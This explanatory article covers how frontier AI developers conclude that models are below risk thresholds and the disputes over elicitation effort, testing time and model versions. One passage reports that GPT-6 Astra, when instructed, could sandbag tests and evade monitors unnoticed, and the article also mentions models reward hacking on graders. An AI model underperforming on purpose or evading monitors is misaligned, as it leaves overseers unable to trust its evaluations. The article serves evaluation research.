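# Disputes over elicitation effort, testing time and model versions in frontier AI risk assessments

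## How a developer concludes that a model is below a risk threshold

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, which describes levels of dangerous capability, called risk thresholds. In it, the company commits to stronger safeguards or limits once a model reaches a threshold. A below-threshold finding is a company's published conclusion, after testing a model, that the model does not reach a given threshold. The finding normally appears in the system card, the safety test report that a developer publishes with a model.

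Outside critics have disputed several of these findings. They charge that the developer did not draw out the model's full ability, gave testers only days, or tested an earlier version than the one it released. Critics can make any of these charges without showing that the model was dangerous. The dispute is over what must be true of the tests before a low score supports the conclusion that the model lacks a capability.

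### OpenAI's risk levels

The main cases concern OpenAI, which has published two versions of its framework. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Each category had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In the CBRN category, a model was rated Low if it was about as useful as a textbook or search engine, and Medium if it gave meaningful help to experts trying to make a known threat. It was rated High if it enabled someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to make a known threat, or enabled an expert to develop a new one. It was rated Critical if it enabled anyone to make a known threat, enabled an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous one, or could run the whole production cycle without a person.

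OpenAI planned to score each model with and without its safety measures. It would release only models that scored Medium or lower with the measures in place, and would stop developing any that still scored Critical. It called its estimates of the levels speculative. This scale still applied when OpenAI released o1 in December 2024.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, keeps only the High and Critical levels. OpenAI said it dropped Low and Medium because they had played no operational part in its work. It also cut the categories to those where it saw a plausible route to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

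| Category | High | Critical | What High requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a person | Strong security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release |
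| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
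| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Strong security controls |

After a High finding, OpenAI must compile a Safeguards Report that describes how the harm could occur, which safeguards are meant to prevent it and how well they work. It may not release the model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical finding also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. A finding below High triggers none of these duties.

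A developer's choice of risk categories also determines which test results can put a model over a threshold. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its usage policies, so no score on a persuasion test can put a model over a threshold.

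OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework again. It still used the High and Critical levels that November, when its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) listed separate biology tests for each.

### From test scores to a finding

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) covers two reasoning models and was the first system card under the second version of the framework. It gives a worked example of how OpenAI concludes that a model is below the High threshold.

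OpenAI cannot test a model by having a novice build a weapon, so it uses tests that stand in for the capabilities named in its framework. It relies first on automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the relevant capability level. It can add slower and more expensive "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside experts. For o3, the biology tests included 350 virology troubleshooting questions and 108 laboratory protocols, each with a serious error added for the model to find. The cybersecurity tests included more than 100 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or server to retrieve a hidden string, and two emulated computer networks to attack.

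OpenAI then had to choose which version of the model to test. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and the one the developer intends to release is the launch candidate. OpenAI ran its automated tests on intermediate checkpoints and repeated them in a final round on the launch candidates. It also made helpful-only versions for testing, which were trained to answer every request. On long-form questions about making a biological threat, the launch candidates refused every operational planning step, while the helpful-only versions scored above 20% in each category. Testing only the launch candidates would have revealed little about what the model knew.

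The models had mixed results against human experts. On the faulty protocols, every version scored below the PhD scientists' consensus score of 54%, and all but one scored below the median scientist's 42%. On a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, no version beat the expert consensus score of 80%, but o3 and o4-mini beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert score of 63%. Both models also beat the average human score on the virology questions.

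In cybersecurity, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges at least once in 12 attempts (pass@12). In the harder of the two networks, modelled on a small online retailer, neither model reached the goal unaided or with a rough plan as a hint, though both often did when OpenAI supplied part of the solution code. OpenAI concluded that neither had succeeded "sufficiently" at the professional challenges. Its framework sets no figure for sufficient success, so an outsider cannot reproduce this judgment from the framework alone.

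The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders appointed by the company's leadership. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive. OpenAI describes this as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, including how robust the tests were. The group only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

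For o3 and o4-mini, the group found that neither model reached High in any category, so no Safeguards Report was due, although OpenAI deployed some safeguards anyway. OpenAI wrote that several tests placed its models "on the cusp" of High and that o3 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, which is nearly the old definition of Medium. Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent commentator, argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower levels had helped people think about how capable a model was. His point is sound in cases like this, because with only two levels left, "not High" covers both a harmless model and one that is nearly High.

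OpenAI still finds some of its newest models to be below a risk threshold. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) that the company rated GPT-6.2 Sol below High for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Astra at High. It rated both models Critical for cybersecurity.

### Who tests and who objects

Developers run most of the tests and draw the conclusions themselves. Outside organisations, called external evaluators, also test models, but they depend on the developer for early access. METR, a research nonprofit, assesses whether advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks. Its main measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Apollo Research tests for deception and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own. The UK AI Security Institute,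 a government body, tested o3 for cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous capabilities. Its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute and now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested o3's cyber and biological capabilities.

Some evaluators now work more closely with developers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors with a secure on-site environment. Independent commentators work from published documents. For example, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through that system card section by section. The press reports changes in the frameworks and complaints about testing to a wider public.

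### What has to hold for the finding to follow

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, summarized the testing of an existing model in four steps: evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and trigger some action if it can. Barnett and Thiergart pointed out that when the model fails, the conclusion rests on the usually unstated assumption that a model evaluators cannot get to perform well on the proxies probably lacks the dangerous ability and is therefore safe to release.

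This reasoning holds only if a model that fails the proxy tests is also unable to do the real task. It fails if the model can cause the same harm by some unforeseen route. The disputes over elicitation, testing time and model versions mostly accept the tests and challenge three assumptions about how the developer used them.

The conclusion depends partly on whether testers drew out the model's full ability. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. A low score after little elicitation may reflect the testers' lack of effort more than the model's lack of ability. How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. For misuse, testers have to match what an attacker could extract. Barnett and Thiergart thought a developer might be able to justify a claim to have done this, because its testers can use versions without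 safety training that the public never sees. For a model that might cause harm on its own, testers have to come close to the true limit of its ability, and Barnett and Thiergart saw no way at the time to justify a claim to have done so.

The finding that a model is below a risk threshold rests on the assumption that testers had enough time for elicitation. Their testing window runs from first access to the release or the decision to release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually exact record of one such window. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and its final report on 13 November. The model was released on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio received access.

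The same record illustrates the assumption that the tested version represents the released one. OpenAI sent SecureBio updated launch-candidate configurations on 6 November, a week before the final report. An early variant, with the automatic filters around the model switched off, had rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them. A report based on the early variant alone would have misdescribed the later one. However, the result concerns refusals, and the variants shared one underlying checkpoint, so it is not evidence of a change in ability.

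All three assumptions matter more when a model fails a test than when it succeeds. One genuine success proves that the model can do the task with some combination of prompt, tools and attempts. Concluding that it cannot do the task requires a claim about every combination an attacker might reasonably try, and the testers have tried only a few.

Suppose a reader thinks a model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it, and that a model without the ability never passes the tests. If the tests would reveal the ability in a model that has it with probability *d*, then a model that fails still has the ability with probability (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). That is about 9% for thorough tests with a *d* of 0.9, but 41% if *d* is 0.3, in which case the failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Nobody knows *d* for a real set of tests, and much of the argument between developers and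 critics amounts to a disagreement about its value.

OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that any one-time elicitation is a "lower bound" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use, and it repeated the warning for o3.

GPT-6 Astra is a clearer example of what a successful test can establish. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in the model, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), expert-led tests had removed this doubt. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the host machine. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user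 account. OpenAI still had to judge whether this amounted to "many" hardened systems, as the definition of Critical requires, but nobody needed to ask whether better prompting would have changed the result.

A success is evidence of a capability only if the model solved the task as intended. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit writing, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have already seen the material, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Models can also score well by exploiting mistakes in a test, which evaluators call cheating or reward hacking.

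A model may now fail a test deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model, when instructed to underperform in tests and evade the company's monitors, could do so without being noticed. This doesn't show that the model does so unprompted, but it adds one more explanation for a low score that a tester would have to rule out.

The "cannot rule out" standard, which OpenAI applied to Astra in August, requires tests to show that the ability is absent. An ordinary finding that a model is below High requires less evidence. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model lacks High capability, and recommend no further action, if the automated test results were below their indicative thresholds.

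## How weak elicitation lowers a test score

The elicitation gap is the best score anyone could achieve with a model minus the score its testers measured. If a model could solve 60% of a set of tasks with the best prompts and tools, but its testers recorded 45%, the gap is 15 percentage points.

Testers see only the 45%. When they stop finding improvements, they cannot tell whether the model has reached its limit or they have run out of ideas. If another team later gets 52%, the testers learn that the gap was at least 7 points, but not that it was 15.

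The definition of "best achievable" also needs some limit on effort. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at what a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of further work on the model. It acknowledges that a score can always be improved, so testers have no clear point at which to stop. They could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but the paper says this is probably too conservative and leaves the right amount open. Some of the work may be inexpensive. Barnett and Thiergart cited a 2023 Epoch AI study by Davidson and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*.

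Researchers can observe both scores in one artificial case, a "password-locked" model trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Its builders know it has the ability, so they can check whether testers find it without the password. In its guidelines for capability elicitation, METR (2024) suggested using such models to check a testing procedure. Passing the check is evidence that the procedure works, but the size of the gap between the two scores in an ordinary model remains unknown.

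### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

A prompt can lower a score by leaving out how a tool works or by failing to ask for careful reasoning. But more elaborate prompts are not always better. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared three prompts on successive OpenAI models, using 100 problems. GPT-4o got 88% right with the bare question, 93% when asked to reason step by step, and 97% with a longer prompt that constrained its reasoning. With the same three prompts, GPT-5 got 97%, 99% and 97%. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for gains, but the result is a reason to be wary of reusing an old model's best prompt on a new one.

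Longer tasks also require a scaffold, which many papers call a harness. This is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Early comparisons suggested that a good scaffold could nearly double a score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with a simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software faults to repair. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. However, the leading scaffolds typically also used more computing, and often had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying. The 29-point difference therefore combines the effects of several kinds of elicitation. The difference was smaller for a newer model on the harder SWE-bench Pro. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude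 Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardized scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold.

Most such comparisons ran each pairing of model and scaffold once, so they could not separate the scaffold's effect from chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds and then reran them with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, switching scaffolds and rerunning the same setup each changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks. On a larger set of tasks, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons. But with one Qwen model, the OpenCode scaffold scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two, apparently because it did not continue responses that hit the output limit. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 14 points higher than one of the others.

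In other recent measurements, too, the choice between competent scaffolds usually mattered little. METR (2026) compared its own general scaffolds with those that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their models, and found no significant difference in time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. On the 53 tasks of *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% with a minimal scaffold, and 73.6% and 69.8% respectively with their makers' products. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a statistical analysis across many tests, in which the range of scores attributed to the choice of model was 5.2 times as wide as the range attributed to the choice of scaffold.

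This evidence comes largely from software tasks and compares working scaffolds. A faulty scaffold can hide most of a model's ability. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, connected the same model and scaffold to 350 software tasks in two ways. The agent solved 19.3% of the tasks with a minimal connection and 71.2% with a full one. The grader could not apply 69.1% of the patches that came through the minimal connection.

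### Failures that testers could fix

A spurious failure is a failed attempt caused by the test setup or a fixable slip rather than a lack of ability. For example, the scaffold may cut off part of the instructions, or the model may refuse or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. METR asks testers to either fix every such failure and rerun the task or count the run as a success. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, testers should try to improve its performance on practice tasks but still count its failures on the real test. METR described this scheme as informed guesswork and had not yet used it in a full evaluation.

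Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of its attempts. Its testers read the transcripts of the other 60% and judge that 70% of those failures, or 42% of all attempts, are spurious. If they can fix half of these, the score can rise by at most 21 points, to 61%.

The score would reach 61% only if every repaired attempt succeeded, and some would probably run into a real difficulty later. About 69% of the attempts without spurious failures succeeded (40 for every 18 that failed). If the repaired attempts succeeded at the same rate, the score would rise to about 54%. If the testers instead counted every spurious failure as a success, as METR's guidelines allow, they would report 82%. All three adjusted scores would pass a cut-off of 50%, which the original score of 40% misses.

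A test score depends heavily on who reads the transcripts and how carefully. In its 2026 comparison of scaffolds, METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. It noticed this only because it looked for tasks on which one scaffold did far worse than another. Earlier, after improving the scaffold for OpenAI's o1, METR had still found many failures that looked fixable.

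Testers can make these problems easier to see by reporting an agent's rate of valid finishes, meaning runs that end normally with a result the grader can read. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded this separately from whether the agent solved the task. Across 52,168 runs, the scaffold with the best task score did not always have the most valid finishes. A low rate of valid finishes is a reason to inspect the setup before drawing conclusions about the model.

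### Repeated attempts

Testers also choose how many tries a model gets. If it solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model solves a task 10% of the time, its chance of solving it at least once is 10% with one attempt and about 72% with twelve. With a cut-off of 50%, the same model falls short with six attempts (47%) and passes with seven (52%).

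The formula applies to a single task, so using it on an average over many tasks can mislead. If a model solves half the tasks 20% of the time and never solves the other half, its average at one attempt is also 10%. Twelve attempts raise that average to only 47%, because extra attempts don't help with the tasks it cannot solve.

The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. They wrote that a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws might make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably would not.

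Repeated attempts also help more when someone can tell which one succeeded. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Resubmission added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they did not. A hacker can usually see whether an exploit worked, but someone following a laboratory protocol may wait weeks to find out. A high pass@*k* on biology questions can therefore overstate the practical help a model gives.

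When every attempt fails, the number of attempts limits what testers can conclude. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If the true success rate were above this limit, *n* failures in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, if each succeeds 10% of the time | 95% upper limit on the success rate, if all fail |
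|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 4 | 34% | 53% |
| 7 | 52% | 35% |
| 12 | 72% | 22% |
| 30 | 96% | 10% |

Four failures are thus compatible with a model that succeeds about half the time. OpenAI had a much stronger result for o3, which never broke through the emulated retailer's network unaided in 30 trials. This puts the upper limit on its success rate at 9.5% per trial. But a model with that success rate would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts, the number OpenAI used for its main measure, and the 30 failures alone do not rule out such a model. OpenAI's record of intermediate steps is better evidence, because it shows that its models did not get very far into the network without help.

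The upper limit also applies only to the setup that OpenAI tested. Both o3 and o4-mini got much further when OpenAI gave them a rough plan. A thousand more trials with the original prompt would have made the limit more precise but wouldn't have shown how far the models could get with a better prompt or scaffold.

### Token budgets

Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and testers usually stop a run after a fixed number of them. A model that is still making progress at that point gets the same score as one that is stuck.

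The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gave a hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a risk threshold. The larger budget was affordable, at an average of about $10 per run, though a full evaluation needs many runs.

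McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, then ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five tests outside cybersecurity. They gave all the models the same simple scaffold and ran each task five times with feedback on submitted answers and five times without. They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same combined budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it.

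| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Solved by one long run | Solved by any of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
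| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only twelve tasks. Still, the table shows why no single budget suits every test. On HealthBench, a larger budget barely helped, while ten separate attempts helped a great deal. On FrontierMath, the newest models did worse when they split their budget between ten runs. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally solved more of the hard tasks at large budgets, so a test that keeps its old limit may increasingly understate what new models can do.

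The Decoder, a technology news site, reported AISI's finding that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the most like real attacks.

Some tests have found little or no benefit from a larger token budget. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models solved almost no more hacking tasks with 5 million tokens than with 2.5 million. When METR quadrupled the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that more spending raised scores on an offensive hacking test but not reliably on a defensive one. Testers can check for this by plotting the score against the tokens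 used. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the final score is only a lower bound. A flat curve is more reassuring, although a different scaffold might make it rise again.

### Refusals and fine-tuning

Refusals hid gpt-oss's ability to answer biology questions, as they had with o3. The released version scored about 0% on long questions about creating biological threats, while human experts scored roughly 20%. Wallace and colleagues made a helpful-only version by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero. They then trained it further on biology problems and on using a web browser. It beat the expert score on the biological threat questions. It still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training on material made for that task.

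The same approach did little to improve hacking. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges, but its improvement on the professional-level ones was within the margin of error. Three other methods each added at most four points. Removing refusals could not raise the score because the original model had never refused these tasks, and web browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which OpenAI had tried to correct in earlier training.

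Older results also suggest that fine-tuning helps most when a model has had little of it. In a study of GPT-4 agents on 195 tasks, METR (2024) found that OpenAI's training after the initial text-prediction stage had raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR raised it further, to 38%, by adding better tools, better prompts and a system for choosing between possible actions, but this gain was not statistically significant. Test scores may therefore fall much further below what a model can do when testers receive a half-trained checkpoint than when they receive a finished model.

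Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, so they put far more effort into elicitation than most tests do. They acknowledged that larger training sets or better scaffolds might still have raised the scores. They also compared gpt-oss mainly with o3, which OpenAI had already found to be below its High capability threshold. The result that gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3 is reassuring only if that earlier finding was right.

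Fine-tuning can also miss an ability altogether. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model may do a task best with a strategy humans don't use, so training it to copy human demonstrations could make it worse at the task. Fine-tuning may also need more examples than the testers have.

### What pushes scores too high

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. The best known is contamination, in which the model has already seen the answers or can look them up. OpenAI reported o3's results on public hacking challenges without web access because the solutions were online. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix for the software fault they were meant to repair in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs. Cutting off internet access does not always prevent contamination.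 Zheng and colleagues found that some task files still contained later versions of the code, from which an agent could copy the solution.

Automatic graders can also award points for cheating or accept work that nobody could use. METR's *Notes* summarize a March 2026 study of code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. METR added that further elicitation or human feedback might close some of this gap, so the result does not show that the models were incapable of acceptable work.

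If a model's inflated score is still below the threshold, the finding holds because the model's true ability is even lower. But testers who correct too much for inflation risk underestimating the model. METR advised them to collect specific evidence that a model had memorized a solution before discarding a high score, and to treat it as a warning sign if exclusions and reruns lowered the total significantly.

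Web access is the hardest case, because a real attacker would have it. Browsing raised the o3 launch candidate's score by 7% on unpublished questions about practical laboratory knowledge, even though the model could not look up the answers. A test without browsing leaves out that help. In their hacking tests, Wallace and colleagues kept the browser but blocked every site they could find that contained a solution, along with any page showing the hidden string. They saw no cases of the model looking up an answer.

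## Charges that developers under-elicited their models

In December 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In its *o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) rated the model Low for autonomy and cybersecurity. It also summarized an evaluation by METR of o1's ability to carry out long tasks on its own. METR would not treat the score as an upper limit on what the model could do.

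### METR's evaluation of o1

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 on multi-step tasks in virtual computer environments. With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model in the comparison. METR then adapted the scaffold to o1, for example by having the agent choose among six options at each step. o1 then beat Claude's score and performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. Claude was tested only with the simple scaffold, so this second comparison favours o1. But the change in o1's own score shows how much the first test had underestimated its abilities.

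METR had several reasons to think o1 could do better still. Its first efforts on the scaffold had produced a large improvement, and about 70% of the remaining failures looked spurious. In some, the agent had failed to use its tools correctly. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training, so it could not match them. The model had also solved a task that METR had never seen a public model solve, in which the agent must work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by experiment.

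A METR staff member explained after the release that METR defined "spurious" broadly and included many problems that small changes to a scaffold would not fix, so the 70% figure does not mean that o1 would have passed most of the tasks it failed. In earlier models, about half of the spurious failures had been fixable with little effort. The previous section's worked example applied the same two proportions to an invented starting score, which rose by 14 to 21 points, so it gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect for o1.

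METR had reached a similar conclusion about o1-preview, the version OpenAI released first. METR found that o1-preview did not outperform the best public model, but could not confidently place an upper limit on its capabilities.

OpenAI's own hacking tests also suggested that o1 could do more than its scores showed. With 12 attempts at each challenge, o1 solved 13% of the university-level challenges and 13% of the professional ones. The older o1-preview had solved 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed the difference largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. If that is right, o1's lower scores are weak evidence of how much it knew about hacking, and better prompts might have raised them. Matching o1-preview's scores would probably not have changed o1's rating, because OpenAI had rated both models Low.

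### Stein-Perlman's case against three developers

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, extended the criticism to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in June 2025. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he charged that the companies under-elicited their models and did not explain why their often strong test results indicated safety. Better elicitation would address only the first charge, because even a perfectly elicited score is hard to interpret if nobody has said what score would indicate danger.

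Stein-Perlman considered the missing explanations the more important problem. OpenAI had written that o3 was close to its High threshold in biology, but had not explained how it knew the model was still below it. He wrote that o3 matched or beat the human experts on most of the biology tests. This somewhat overstated the results, because o3 had trailed the scientists at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI also did not say what score on the professional hacking challenges would indicate a dangerous capability, although its research agent, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them without internet access.

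Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests of chemical and biological knowledge without human scores for comparison. It concluded from open-ended expert testing that the model did not consistently help with the hardest stages of making a weapon, but gave few details of that testing.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic kept comparing Sonnet with Opus, and that being weaker than Opus did not show Sonnet was below the threshold. He also said the threshold was absurd for one of Anthropic's tests, a set of questions about biological weapons. In Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), a model reached this test's threshold if it matched or beat experts with doctorates on at least 27 of 33 questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the experts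 on 17.

His evidence of weak elicitation was more scattered because the companies published too little for a systematic analysis. He instead offered what he called "cherry-picked" examples, which can show that weak elicitation occurred but not how common it was.

One example came from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. A score of 0 matches the model's starting solution, and 1 matches an expert's. On four tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had previously measured 0.51 for the older model. The gap between the two testers' scores for the older model was 0.30, ten times the gap Anthropic measured between the two models.

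Anthropic wrote that it had modified the tasks and that differences in infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic's elicitation was simply worse, but he acknowledged that METR's way of reporting scores was complicated and that he had not investigated it. It is therefore unclear from these figures how much of the difference came from elicitation. Even a score of 0.51 is only about halfway to expert performance, so it does not show that the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, though it does weaken Anthropic's description of the model as "well below human performance". Stein-Perlman also noticed that Anthropic had run one task only four times, although its results varied widely between trials.

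In another example, Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it instead reported the average success rate of single attempts. The model solved an average of 9.65 of 42 hard software tasks, or 23%, which was below Anthropic's 50% threshold.

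Anthropic ran 20 attempts, so 23% is a fairly precise estimate of the single-attempt rate. It is a much weaker guide to what the model would score with ten tries per task. If the model always solved the same tasks and never solved the others, it would still score 23%. If it had a 23% chance of solving each task on every try, it would score about 93%, because 1 − 0.77^10 ≈ 0.93. The true figure is between these two and could be above or below 50%. Calculating it requires the results for each task, which Anthropic has but readers of the system card do not.

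Single attempts are still a defensible measure. Anthropic defined this threshold as being able to do most of the tasks "reliably", and a model that needs ten tries is not reliable. Stein-Perlman said that someone at Anthropic he considered reasonable disagreed with him on this point. Counting several attempts makes more sense when the user can recognize the successful one, as a programmer with good automatic tests usually can. Google DeepMind switched from counting one attempt to counting several on its only test of AI research ability, and its reported score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

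The largest difference was in Meta's cybersecurity tests. Meta's models scored low, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. When other researchers reran the tests and let the model reason step by step and use tools, its score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman agreed with Meta that the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, but the original tests had not established this. Meta later acknowledged that the lack of reasoning and tools was a limitation, but kept the same method.

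Stein-Perlman was unsure how much under-elicitation mattered. He did not expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions, and he thought their safety frameworks were weak or vague. He also did not see the tests informing governments. If he was right, better elicitation would make system cards more accurate without changing what companies released. OpenAI's pause of some internal work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 is some evidence against this view.

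### What developers disclosed about elicitation

In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) offered a more systematic comparison. It compared the chemical and biological tests in the system cards or equivalent reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a 28-item reporting standard that Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had helped to write. Two people independently assessed most of the tests, and all three authors settled disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

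None of the three companies described its elicitation in full. None gave an example question from its tests or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion, which supports Stein-Perlman's complaint about missing explanations.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met | Details given | Details omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | Human scores on the virology test; an explanation of how it had changed the protocol test | Full elicitation conditions; margins of error on the virology test; the effect of choosing an easier answer format |
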